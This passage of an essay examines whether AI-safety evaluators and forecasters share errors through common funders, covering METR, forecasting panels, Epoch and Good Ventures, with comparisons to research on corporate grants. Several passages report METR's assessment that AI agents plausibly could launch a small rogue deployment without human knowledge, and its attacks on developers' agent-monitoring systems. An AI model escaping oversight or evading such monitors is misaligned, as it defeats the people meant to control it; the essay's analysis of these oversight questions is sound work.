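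A commenter on the results argued that the organisers had chosen people who already shared a cluster of views, shown them prominent memos about AI-enabled human takeovers, then polled them and reported agreement. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking in the field. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Neither side had data showing how much the memos mattered. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the summit, has been a large Open Philanthropy grantee, so a funder's outlook could spread through the choice of attendees as well as through grants to overseers.

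A guest list of this kind should make the sample more uniform than the field, yet the answers were still very spread out. This is evidence against the idea that everyone in AI safety repeats one opinion, but weaker evidence against shared error. Nobody in the published sample gave an answer below 5%, so if the right answer to the summit's question was 1%, all 59 people were too high, even though some of their answers differed by as much as 90 points.

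### Forecasts with an answer

Forecasts are the best available test of shared error because some have already proved right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its panels' views rather than its own, so when it writes that experts underestimated AI, it is criticising the people it surveyed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's first large set of answers comes from a tournament it ran between June and October 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher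 on three standard benchmarks than participants had expected, and that the superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

A newer panel also forecast too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score that any AI model would get on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

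The panel's forecast was probably too slow, but five years overstates the error. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A model that could solve 20% of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time, assuming its successes are independent. The forecast question also uses the *best* score, so one lucky run by one model is enough to settle it.

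A later forecast may also prove too low. In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's "80% time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the best AI model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was about 84% of the increase that the experts expected by December.

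The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, included many dated predictions. Early in 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on quantifiable measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, eight months of progress in the scenario would take a little over twelve.

The 65% is an average of measures with very different results. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said that AI companies' revenue had run ahead of the scenario. A very low score on another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, came mostly from the team revising its estimate of how large the effect had been at the start. The scenario was also somewhat faster than its authors' median expectations, so they would have predicted some of the shortfall.

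| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, hard programming problems, best score in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Institute's experts, METR 80% horizon at end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Not settled, probably too slow |
| AI Futures Project, pace of progress in 2025 | 100% of scenario | About 65% | Too fast |

The institute and the AI Futures Project have different known funders and made opposite errors, but any of several other differences could explain the result without the funding. The institute's panel has hundreds of members, while the AI Futures Project is a small team with a strong common view. The panel answered a question about a benchmark score, and the project wrote a story with dates in it.

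The direction of the panel's error is more informative. The institute's funder, Coefficient, gives largely because it thinks very capable AI may arrive soon, so you would expect a panel trying to please it to forecast progress that was too fast. The panel's forecasts were too slow. Members of the public, who have the least reason to care about AI safety grants, forecast even slower progress. They expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. People seem to find rapid growth hard to forecast regardless of who funds the survey.

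The panel isn't wholly independent, though. The most common employers of its policy experts include RAND, Epoch AI and GovAI, along with the AI Now Institute. A legislator who treated the panel's median and Epoch's trend lines as two separate opinions could be counting some of the same people twice.

Measuring how correlated two groups' errors are requires many questions that both groups have answered, and three forecasts are too few. Even with ten questions, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

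### Different paymasters, same numbers

A cleaner comparison would have two evaluators with different funding examine the same thing. METR and the British government's AI Security Institute come close, because both have analysed METR's time horizons. In January 2026 METR estimated that the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

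Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 17 and the second by about 7. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they use different success rates and the second includes newer data. Both indicate very fast growth, but this is weak confirmation because both rest on METR's measurements. If METR's tasks suit AI models better than real work does, the government analysts' estimate will contain the same error. The two groups' funding is also not entirely separate, as METR lists the institute among its supporters.

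Many other overseers use each other's work in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast METR's horizon. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes an earlier pilot survey that the two organisations ran together, with eight experts and ten superforecasters. Epoch AI produced *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. Epoch and METR also jointly built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Epoch's main donor isn't on METR's donor list, yet a flaw in MirrorCode would mislead both organisations.

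People move between these organisations too. METR's staff list includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to oversee Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, and Ryan Greenblatt, previously of Redwood Research. If Cotra's judgement influences METR's research, some of her former employer's outlook may come with her, although none of its money does. (It may equally have been her outlook in the first place.)

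Evaluators sometimes differ in method. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. In reaching these conclusions, METR gave little weight to demonstrations of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, the kind of test that made Apollo's name.

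This difference could make their errors less alike, because METR also learns from incidents in real use. But METR's evidence relied partly on incidents that companies chose to report, which is a weakness. Mallen of Redwood Research thinks that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal, and METR agrees on this important point. It knew of no agent, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR and Redwood have different known funders, but they have Greenblatt in common, so this agreement is less independent than it looks from the donor lists.

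### Results that a funder might not have wanted

In 2025 METR published a finding that AI tools slowed down skilled programmers. AI that can do research by itself is a large part of METR's threat model, so this was not an obvious way to please donors who fear rapid progress. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with the tools. They had expected to finish 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed they had finished 20% faster.

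Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted time savings of nearly 40%. Three groups with no common funder had therefore all predicted savings when the work actually took longer. If one foundation had funded all three, critics would surely have blamed it for their shared error.

METR reported a follow-up in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so leaving them out would make it look less useful than it was.

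METR published a result that undercut the case for rapid progress, then published evidence that the result was out of date and explained why readers shouldn't rely on the new figures either. That sequence shows little sign of a funder's influence. However, it is one research programme at one organisation, and METR had a variety of donors. The same conduct by a group that relied mainly on one donor would be better evidence about the effect of a common funder.

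Epoch is such a group. In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch's newsletter that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work, not research and development. That view fits poorly with Coefficient's strong interest in whether AI can automate AI research. The following month Erdil, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It would build simulated workplaces in which AI models learn to do people's jobs. Many people worried about AI risk think speeding up automation is close to the last thing their donations should fund.

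The episode is good evidence that Coefficient's grants didn't impose a view on Epoch's staff, because three senior people worked there under its funding and reached very different conclusions from Coefficient's about what to do. But they left, and their departure would affect Epoch's later publications in much the same way as if the funder had selected against them.

Examples like these also come from a biased sample, because surprising findings get press coverage and start-ups get announced, while outsiders don't hear about abandoned projects. An overseer that published only one in ten of its unwelcome results could still point critics to that one. A fair count would need a list of every project the overseers began, including studies they never published.

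## Two case reports: METR in 2026 and Good Ventures in 2024

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic and named METR as a possible one. Two days later, Kevin Bass, a Substack author, wrote on X that METR depended on Anthropic's success, and called for a Congressional investigation. The New York Post also argued that METR was not independent, as did the writer SE Gyges in a post called *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

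The critics made specific claims about one overseer, METR, and outsiders can check some of them. In the Good Ventures case, nobody doubts that the funder used its power when it decided in 2024 to stop funding several areas, but people disagree about how far the effects spread.

### From Anthropic's shares to METR

Kevin Bass (2026) describes a funding loop. Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, which funds METR and groups that publicise the dangers of AI, such as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In Bass's account, public alarm makes Anthropic's models look powerful and creates work for evaluators. The shares then rise, and Good Ventures has more to give away. Bass argues that METR therefore can't damage Anthropic without risking its own funding, and concludes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll".

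Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify Bass's claims, cites a Forbes report that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, or about $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. Bass gives the same figure as a minimum, but by Forbes' estimate it is the maximum.

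He also claims that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, which looks wrong. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't name Anthropic. If that total excludes the stake, the shares are at most 7.7/(10.1 + 7.7), or 43%, of the combined assets. If it includes the stake at Forbes' earlier estimate of $500 million, they are about 45%. Both calculations assume that the other assets have kept their value. Still, 45% in one private company would be a very large exposure, and Bass's broader point that Good Ventures could have far less to give if Anthropic failed still holds.

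Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. This addresses a charge of self-enrichment, but Bass's main complaint was about the foundation's grantees. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. That reply is also narrow, because Coefficient advises Good Ventures on what to fund and so may help decide where any gains go.

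Bass's argument is much weaker on how money gets from Good Ventures to METR. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient appears on METR's list of donors. Critics pointed to a 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a team called ARC Evals. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced its departure in September 2023 and became a separate nonprofit that December. The grant therefore went to ARC, which also did other research, before METR had its own accounts. It helps explain METR's origins but gives the funder little influence over METR today.

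Critics also cited $10 million that reportedly reached METR through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient. This would matter more because it would be a recent grant that METR's donor list didn't reveal. Coefficient did give RAND $10 million for AI evaluation in September 2025, but the matching amount doesn't establish that the money went to METR. RAND or METR would have to disclose how much RAND paid METR and which gift the money came from to settle the question.

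Suppose the report is right and every dollar came from Coefficient. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and $10 million is about 14% of that. METR would notice the loss, but it would survive. (Protos doubles the $71 million to give an "annualized" $142 million. That doesn't follow, because donors may have promised the money over several years.)

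Bass could have made a stronger case with a different donor, Jaan Tallinn. METR's list includes recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round. If he still holds shares, METR has taken money from someone who gains when Anthropic does, and the link doesn't run through ARC or RAND. How much of METR's income comes from him isn't public, so the strength of the link is unknown.

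### Tokens and personal ties

The best-documented link is METR's free use of AI companies' models, rather than funding from a foundation. The companies normally charge by the token, a small chunk of text, but METR gets large numbers of tokens free. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them could disrupt work unrelated to its own models. METR doesn't publish what the tokens would have cost.

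Anthropic and OpenAI both give METR free tokens. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with developers in general, but no obvious reason to favour one of the two over the other unless it is much more generous.

Access to unreleased models matters more than the price of tokens, because METR could buy tokens for public models if it had to, but donors can't provide access to unreleased ones. METR's list of risk assessments marks three model evaluations as done without company involvement, and all three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The list marks every evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model as a partnership.

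Anthropic and Coefficient Giving also have personal ties. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and another co-founder of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient. One commenter quoted by Protos said there would be a direct conflict if any of Coefficient's board members were large donors to METR, but nobody in the exchange showed that any of them is. Extending the connection to METR would still require evidence of money from Coefficient.

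In the table, a link is "documented" if someone involved or a public record confirms it, "disputed" if the accounts conflict, and "conjectured" if critics infer it from other facts.

| Alleged link | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit holds Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | Documented | Moskovitz confirms it, though the value is an estimate |
| Open Philanthropy funded METR's parent in 2022 | Documented | The grant predates METR's independence |
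| $10 million came from Coefficient through RAND | Conjectured | The size of a grant to RAND fits, but doesn't identify METR's money |
| Good Ventures is METR's main backer now | Disputed | Bass asserts it, and METR's donor list omits it |
| AI companies give METR free tokens | Documented | METR discloses it |
| Family ties join Anthropic and Coefficient | Documented | No evidence that they affect METR's work |
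| METR softens findings to protect Anthropic's shares | Conjectured | Bass infers it from the incentives |

Apart from the tokens, the links that critics documented are mostly old or indirect. The two links that would give Coefficient real power over METR are in doubt.

### METR's rules on conflicts of interest

METR replied with a set of rules. It refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, and it says funders have no say over its projects. According to its conflict-of-interest policy, as quoted by Protos, METR also "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". If METR can't remove a conflict that bears on an assessment of a company, it promises to disclose the conflict in the report.

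METR's rule on donations from employees of AI companies used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to these donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR gave this as an example of its own conflicting incentives. The appeal doesn't show that METR took any such money, but the older rule would have let people whose wealth depended on the developers pay for nearly half of METR's work, so criticism based on that rule would have been reasonable.

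The current rule still has a gap, because it covers employment but not ownership. An engineer at Anthropic with $50,000 of its shares can't give to METR, but an outside investor with $50 million of shares apparently can. Anthropic's own conditions, as described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, have a similar gap. They require evaluators to be independent of the company, for instance by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it, but they don't restrict the evaluators' donors.

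Outsiders can check whether METR accepts a certain kind of donation more easily than whether funders influence its choice of projects. But METR has less to fear from an annoyed donor because it has more money than it can readily turn into staff. In the appeal, it described a shortage of excellent researchers as its central constraint, made worse by what AI companies pay. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that by 2026 METR had raised a great deal of money and was still struggling to hire.

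### The reports of 5 November

Anthropic later gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR can publicly question those redactions. SecureBio got a lower tier of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Experts were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them.

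By then METR was already working on a separate investigation into how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of more AI. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, dangerous capabilities could arrive with little warning. METR staff studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

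METR published its results on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.
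- Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, mainly by helping human researchers and not by working alone.
- METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

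A second report that day reviewed part of the risk report Anthropic had published in August. METR compared the public text with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In her own post, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

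METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research. By November, METR believed a large speed-up was under way.

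The redactions make the November findings hard to check. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on material it couldn't show. By contrast, METR had assessed four companies together in the spring, and *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company had redacted information that mattered to the conclusions.

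METR warned in its main report that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and METR's own team still disagreed about it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He added that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own.

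His defence is reasonable, but most of METR's evidence is missing. If METR had published it, a suspicious reader could have ignored the donors and checked the argument. Without it, the reader has to decide whether to trust METR, so questions about its donors matter more. Anthropic's redactions therefore somewhat weakened the independence that McCandlish was praising.

### What harsh or mild findings would prove

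The November reports count against Bass's argument, though they may not refute it. METR contradicted Anthropic's published account of a central safety question shortly before the company expected to sell shares to the public. An evaluator that wanted above all to protect those shares could easily have emphasised its uncertainty and agreed with the August report.

But the finding was not clearly bad for Anthropic's share price. "Anthropic's research is moving twice as fast" would alarm someone worried about losing control of AI and appeal to an investor. Bass could also claim that the reports support him, because his theory holds that alarm about AI makes the company look powerful. But he could have claimed the same of a reassuring report, by calling it a favour to Anthropic, so neither result would be evidence for his theory.

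The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose you initially think an evaluator is equally likely to be honest, to go easy on the company, or to exaggerate danger to keep its donors worried. The second column gives the chance that each kind of evaluator would publish an alarming report, and the rest follows from Bayes' rule.

| Kind of evaluator | Chance of an alarming report | Probability after an alarming report | Probability after a reassuring report |
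|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| Lenient | 30% | 17% | 58% |
| Exaggerating | 90% | 50% | 8% |

An alarming report makes it less likely that the evaluator is lenient and more likely that it exaggerates, and a reassuring report does the reverse. With these numbers, neither report changes the one-in-three chance that the evaluator is honest. Other numbers would change that chance somewhat, but it is still hard to judge an evaluator's honesty from its conclusion whenever the suspected biases are in opposite directions.

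The November reports therefore count against the specific charge that METR protects Anthropic by reassuring the public, but they do little to show that METR is unbiased. A mild report would not have proved capture either. Mowshowitz summarised another METR review as questioning the method of an Anthropic risk report while affirming that the risk was low. A lenient evaluator might well write such a review, since criticising a method harms the company less than rejecting its conclusion, but an honest evaluator might also write it if the risk was low and Anthropic's argument for that was poor.

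Comparing how METR treats different companies is more useful than judging the tone of a single report, and METR has published one fairly close pair of cases. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing much the same at OpenAI. METR reported new vulnerabilities in both cases. If it had been shielding Anthropic, it might have published only OpenAI's. This is modest evidence, because the scope and staffing differed and a count of vulnerabilities wouldn't show how serious they were, but it bears on favouritism more directly than the donor lists do.

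The November work also gives weak evidence about shared error. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's new estimate is about right, he was too low, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had been about the pace of benchmark progress. METR and the institute have different known funders. But they were answering different questions, and METR's new estimate is unconfirmed, so it can't establish that Greenblatt was wrong.

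A more worrying possibility is that overseers with different funders share an error because they rely on the same estimate. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR warned that this index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look too large. It also warned that the index could err in the other direction, since it had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Other overseers can't reanalyse the evidence that Anthropic removed. If they base forecasts and policy advice on METR's estimate of a doubling, they will all inherit any mistake in it, whoever their donors are. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis, but that will presumably rest on the same internal data.

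In this case the developer had more visible leverage than any funder. Anthropic decided what METR saw and what it could publish, and no donor is known to have done either.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few sub-causes, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It didn't plan to enter new causes in the near term, but it expected to keep increasing its giving in its remaining areas. The sub-causes it left included the welfare of invertebrates and wild animals, the possible moral status of digital minds, and parts of the rationalist community, a network formed around the web forum LessWrong by people interested in reasoning and AI risk.

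Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, argued that the 5% understated the effect. He said groups still funded by Good Ventures would now avoid subjects and associations that might embarrass the foundation. They would often have to guess which to avoid, and cautious groups would avoid too much.

Moskovitz joined the online discussion and objected to the idea that he cared only about reputation. He said that controversial grants also took up his time and energy, and that he wanted the foundation's giving to reflect his own values. Berger, who then led Open Philanthropy, described the exits as Good Ventures' decision and hoped to find other donors for work his staff still thought worthwhile.

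Habryka and Berger can both be right, because a small part of a funder's budget can be most of a field's income. Suppose a foundation gives away $500 million a year and supplies $4 million of a small field's $5 million. If it leaves, the field loses 80% of its income, but the foundation can truthfully call the change minor because it affects only 0.8% of its budget.

The episode also shows that the usual description of Coefficient as the common funder is incomplete. Open Philanthropy's staff could recommend grants, but Good Ventures could still refuse to fund an entire area. A grantee therefore had to satisfy both the adviser and the donor for its funding to be secure. Another donor that followed Open Philanthropy's advice but did not share Moskovitz's objections could have protected a grantee from such a refusal, though it would not have made the advice more varied.

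Habryka's wider claim, that grantees conform to what they expect the funder to want, is harder to establish than the lost grants. He knew the grantees well, but he had also lost funding and had reason to see the decision as harmful. Better evidence would be a list of projects that groups *outside* the dropped areas abandoned after June 2024, with their reasons and dates. It would have to distinguish projects abandoned out of fear of the funder from ordinary changes of plan, and grantees who were afraid might not want to contribute.

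Even a long list of that kind would mostly be evidence of shared focus, and few of the areas Good Ventures dropped involve testing AI models or forecasting their progress. To find correlated error, you would need grantees' answers to the same questions from before and after the withdrawal, and a way to tell which answers were wrong.

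## Studies of grants and judgement in other fields

Researchers in other fields have compared what large numbers of funded and unfunded groups say, which nobody has yet done for AI overseers. The best studies cover companies that give to nonprofits or pay for drug trials. Foundations that fund schools policy or malaria research are more like the funders of AI overseers, but there is less evidence about them. None of these researchers could randomly assign who paid whom, as economists did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, so they always have to consider whether funders chose people who already agreed with them.

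### Corporate gifts and comments on federal rules

Before finalising a rule, an American federal agency normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments on it. Companies and nonprofits both comment, and an official might use the nonprofits' opinions to check the companies' claims. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested whether nonprofits' comments vary with the money they receive from companies.

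Bertrand and colleagues' data run from 2003 to 2016 and include 892 large companies, which made 16,008 comments on 5,438 rules. They also include 11,002 nonprofits that had received money from a corporate foundation and had commented at least once. The researchers matched the comments to the foundations' tax records. They couldn't trace gifts that companies or their executives made directly, so any influence bought that way is missing.

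For every combination of company, nonprofit and year, they recorded whether both had commented on the same rule. This happened in only 0.175% of cases, since most pairs, such as an aircraft maker and a food bank, have little in common. They then measured how much more often it happened when the company's foundation had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before.

| What the comparison allows for | Increase after a recent gift (percentage points) | Increase relative to 0.175% |
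|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 | 667% |
| The year, and how active each company and each nonprofit is in general | 0.727 | 415% |
| The year, and how often this pair usually comments together | 0.133 | 76% |
| The pair's usual habit, and how active each of the two was that year | 0.080 | 46% |

The first row is roughly what you would find by reading a list of grants and noticing that grantees work on the donor's subjects. The third row compares each pair only with itself in other years, and 89% of the link disappears. Companies mostly gave to nonprofits that were already interested in the same rules. Attributing the whole first figure to the money would therefore overstate its short-term effect almost ninefold.

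The third row could also understate the effect of money. If a company gives to a group every year and permanently changes what the group works on, that change becomes part of the pair's baseline and drops out of the comparison, leaving only effects that come and go with the gifts. This is a serious limitation for AI overseers because some, such as GovAI, have had almost continuous support, so there are few years without a recent gift to compare with the others.

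The timing of the gifts helps to separate influence from prior agreement. A bank and a housing charity may both care about mortgage rules, but a constant interest can't explain why they comment together more often just after a gift. Bertrand and colleagues also checked gifts made in the year *after* the comments. In the strictest comparison, these later gifts were not associated with joint comments, although they should have been if shared interests had slowly drawn a company and a nonprofit together.

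However, large companies employ people to watch the agencies, so they can often anticipate a rule. They may give money to a group that already agrees with them shortly before its opinion becomes useful. The gift would then come before the group's comment without having changed anybody's mind. Bertrand and colleagues call this "facilitation", as opposed to "comments for sale", and their timing tests can't fully separate the two.

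One of their examples fits either explanation. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that works for affordable housing and credit. In 2011 both asked for looser mortgage rules. The bank warned that some borrowers would be unable to get a loan, and the institute objected to a required down payment of 20%. The bank would have wanted its grantee to write this, but a group that represents poorer borrowers could easily have written it without the grant.

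Grants can mislead officials even when they only help nonprofits express views they already hold. Suppose six nonprofits oppose a draft rule and four favour it, and each has a 50% chance of being able to afford to comment. An official can expect three comments against and two in favour. If a company pays for all six opponents to comment, the expected numbers become six against and two in favour, and the opponents' share of comments rises from 60% to 75%.

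### Whether the grantees' opinions moved

Two organisations can comment on the same rule and still disagree about it, so Bertrand and colleagues also compared what the comments said. They used word counts to score how similar any two comments were, giving more weight to unusual words. When a company had recently given money to a grantee, their comments on the same rule were 4.7% of a standard deviation more similar than other pairs of comments.

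Comparing each pair only with itself raised the estimate to 6.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 13%. Even the central estimate is small, since it would move a typical pair only from the 50th percentile of similarity to the 52nd if similarity follows a bell curve. Gifts made after the comments had a smaller estimated link with similarity, as the influence theory predicts, but when the model included both kinds of gift, neither estimate was generally statistically significant.

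A second test measured how negative each comment was, to check whether grantees were using the company's vocabulary to argue against it. It found no sign of this, but also no sign that the grantees' tone had moved towards the company's. So the study has fairly strong evidence that gifts are associated with a change in which rules nonprofits comment on, but much weaker evidence that gifts change what nonprofits say about those rules. This suggests that a common funder is more likely to lead AI overseers to focus on the same issues than to make the same errors.

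Officials seemed to respond to the extra comments. When a recent grantee had commented too, the agency's discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Agencies that regularly name commenters also mentioned the company 33% more often in these cases. Allowing for the company's lobbying of the agency barely changed these figures. Some of this pattern might still arise because companies enlist their grantees on the rules they care about most and also write better comments of their own on those rules.

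This result may apply to AI policy even if no AI funder has ever changed a grantee's mind. A legislator who hears the same warning from three institutes may count it as three separate opinions without knowing that one donor funded all three to take part. But most AI overseers name their donors on their websites, though usually without amounts, whereas an agency official would have had to search company foundations' tax forms to learn who the donors were.

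Some documented cases were much more blatant than average. Bertrand and colleagues report that the Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sent regulators text copied word for word from the lobbying materials of a power company that funded it. In St Louis, a coal company stopped its grants to another branch after the branch criticised fossil fuels to the federal environmental regulator. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the reply began "We only give money to our friends".

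These cases became public through lawsuits, leaks and reporters' investigations, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. Most gifts presumably have nothing to do with policy.

The donors in these studies had money at stake in particular rules. Coefficient Giving has no product that a regulator could restrict, although Good Ventures' indirect interest in Anthropic makes the difference less clear than it would be for most foundations. Some grantees in the studies also had little to lose from being wrong, whereas an AI evaluator's reputation depends on its opinions about AI. For example, one of the AT&T grantees that wrote in support of the company's merger with T-Mobile was a homeless shelter in Louisiana.

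Research and policy groups commented on rules more than the average nonprofit, but a gift made less difference to whether they commented. The result was marginally significant at best, so it supports only mild optimism about overseers.

The study also measures how close grantees are to their donor, not to each other. Suppose two grantees' errors each correlate with the donor's errors at 0.3, and nothing else connects the two grantees. Their errors then correlate with each other at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and five such grantees would be worth 3.7 independent judges. If each grantee's correlation with the donor were 0.7, the correlation between grantees would be 0.49, and the five would be worth 1.7. A donor therefore has to influence its grantees strongly to remove most of the benefit of having several, unless something else also links them, as shared training and shared data probably do in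 AI safety.

### Climate-sceptic groups with and without certain donors

On climate change, unlike in the study of federal rules, the right answer is known. Farrell (2015), in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, studied 164 organisations that promoted sceptical views about it, including think tanks, foundations and trade associations. All of them contradicted an overwhelming scientific consensus, so they shared an error.

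Farrell collected everything these organisations published about climate change between 1993 and 2013, a total of 40,785 texts and over 39 million words. He used software to measure how often each group wrote about particular themes, then compared the groups that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations with those that hadn't. According to *Chart Shows Why 'CO2 is Good' For Climate Science Denial Groups* (2016) by DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, 84 of the 164 groups had received such money.

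The funded groups wrote more about the claims that carbon dioxide is good for the planet and that the climate is only going through a natural long-term cycle. But DeSmog also reports that funding made little or no difference to how much the groups attacked Al Gore or discussed cap-and-trade laws.

Farrell chose the organisations because they were sceptical, so his comparison can't show whether money makes a group sceptical. That would require a sample of institutes with differing opinions about climate change. About 80 of his groups shared the error without any recorded money from these donors, so giving each of the 164 organisations a different funder might not have corrected it.

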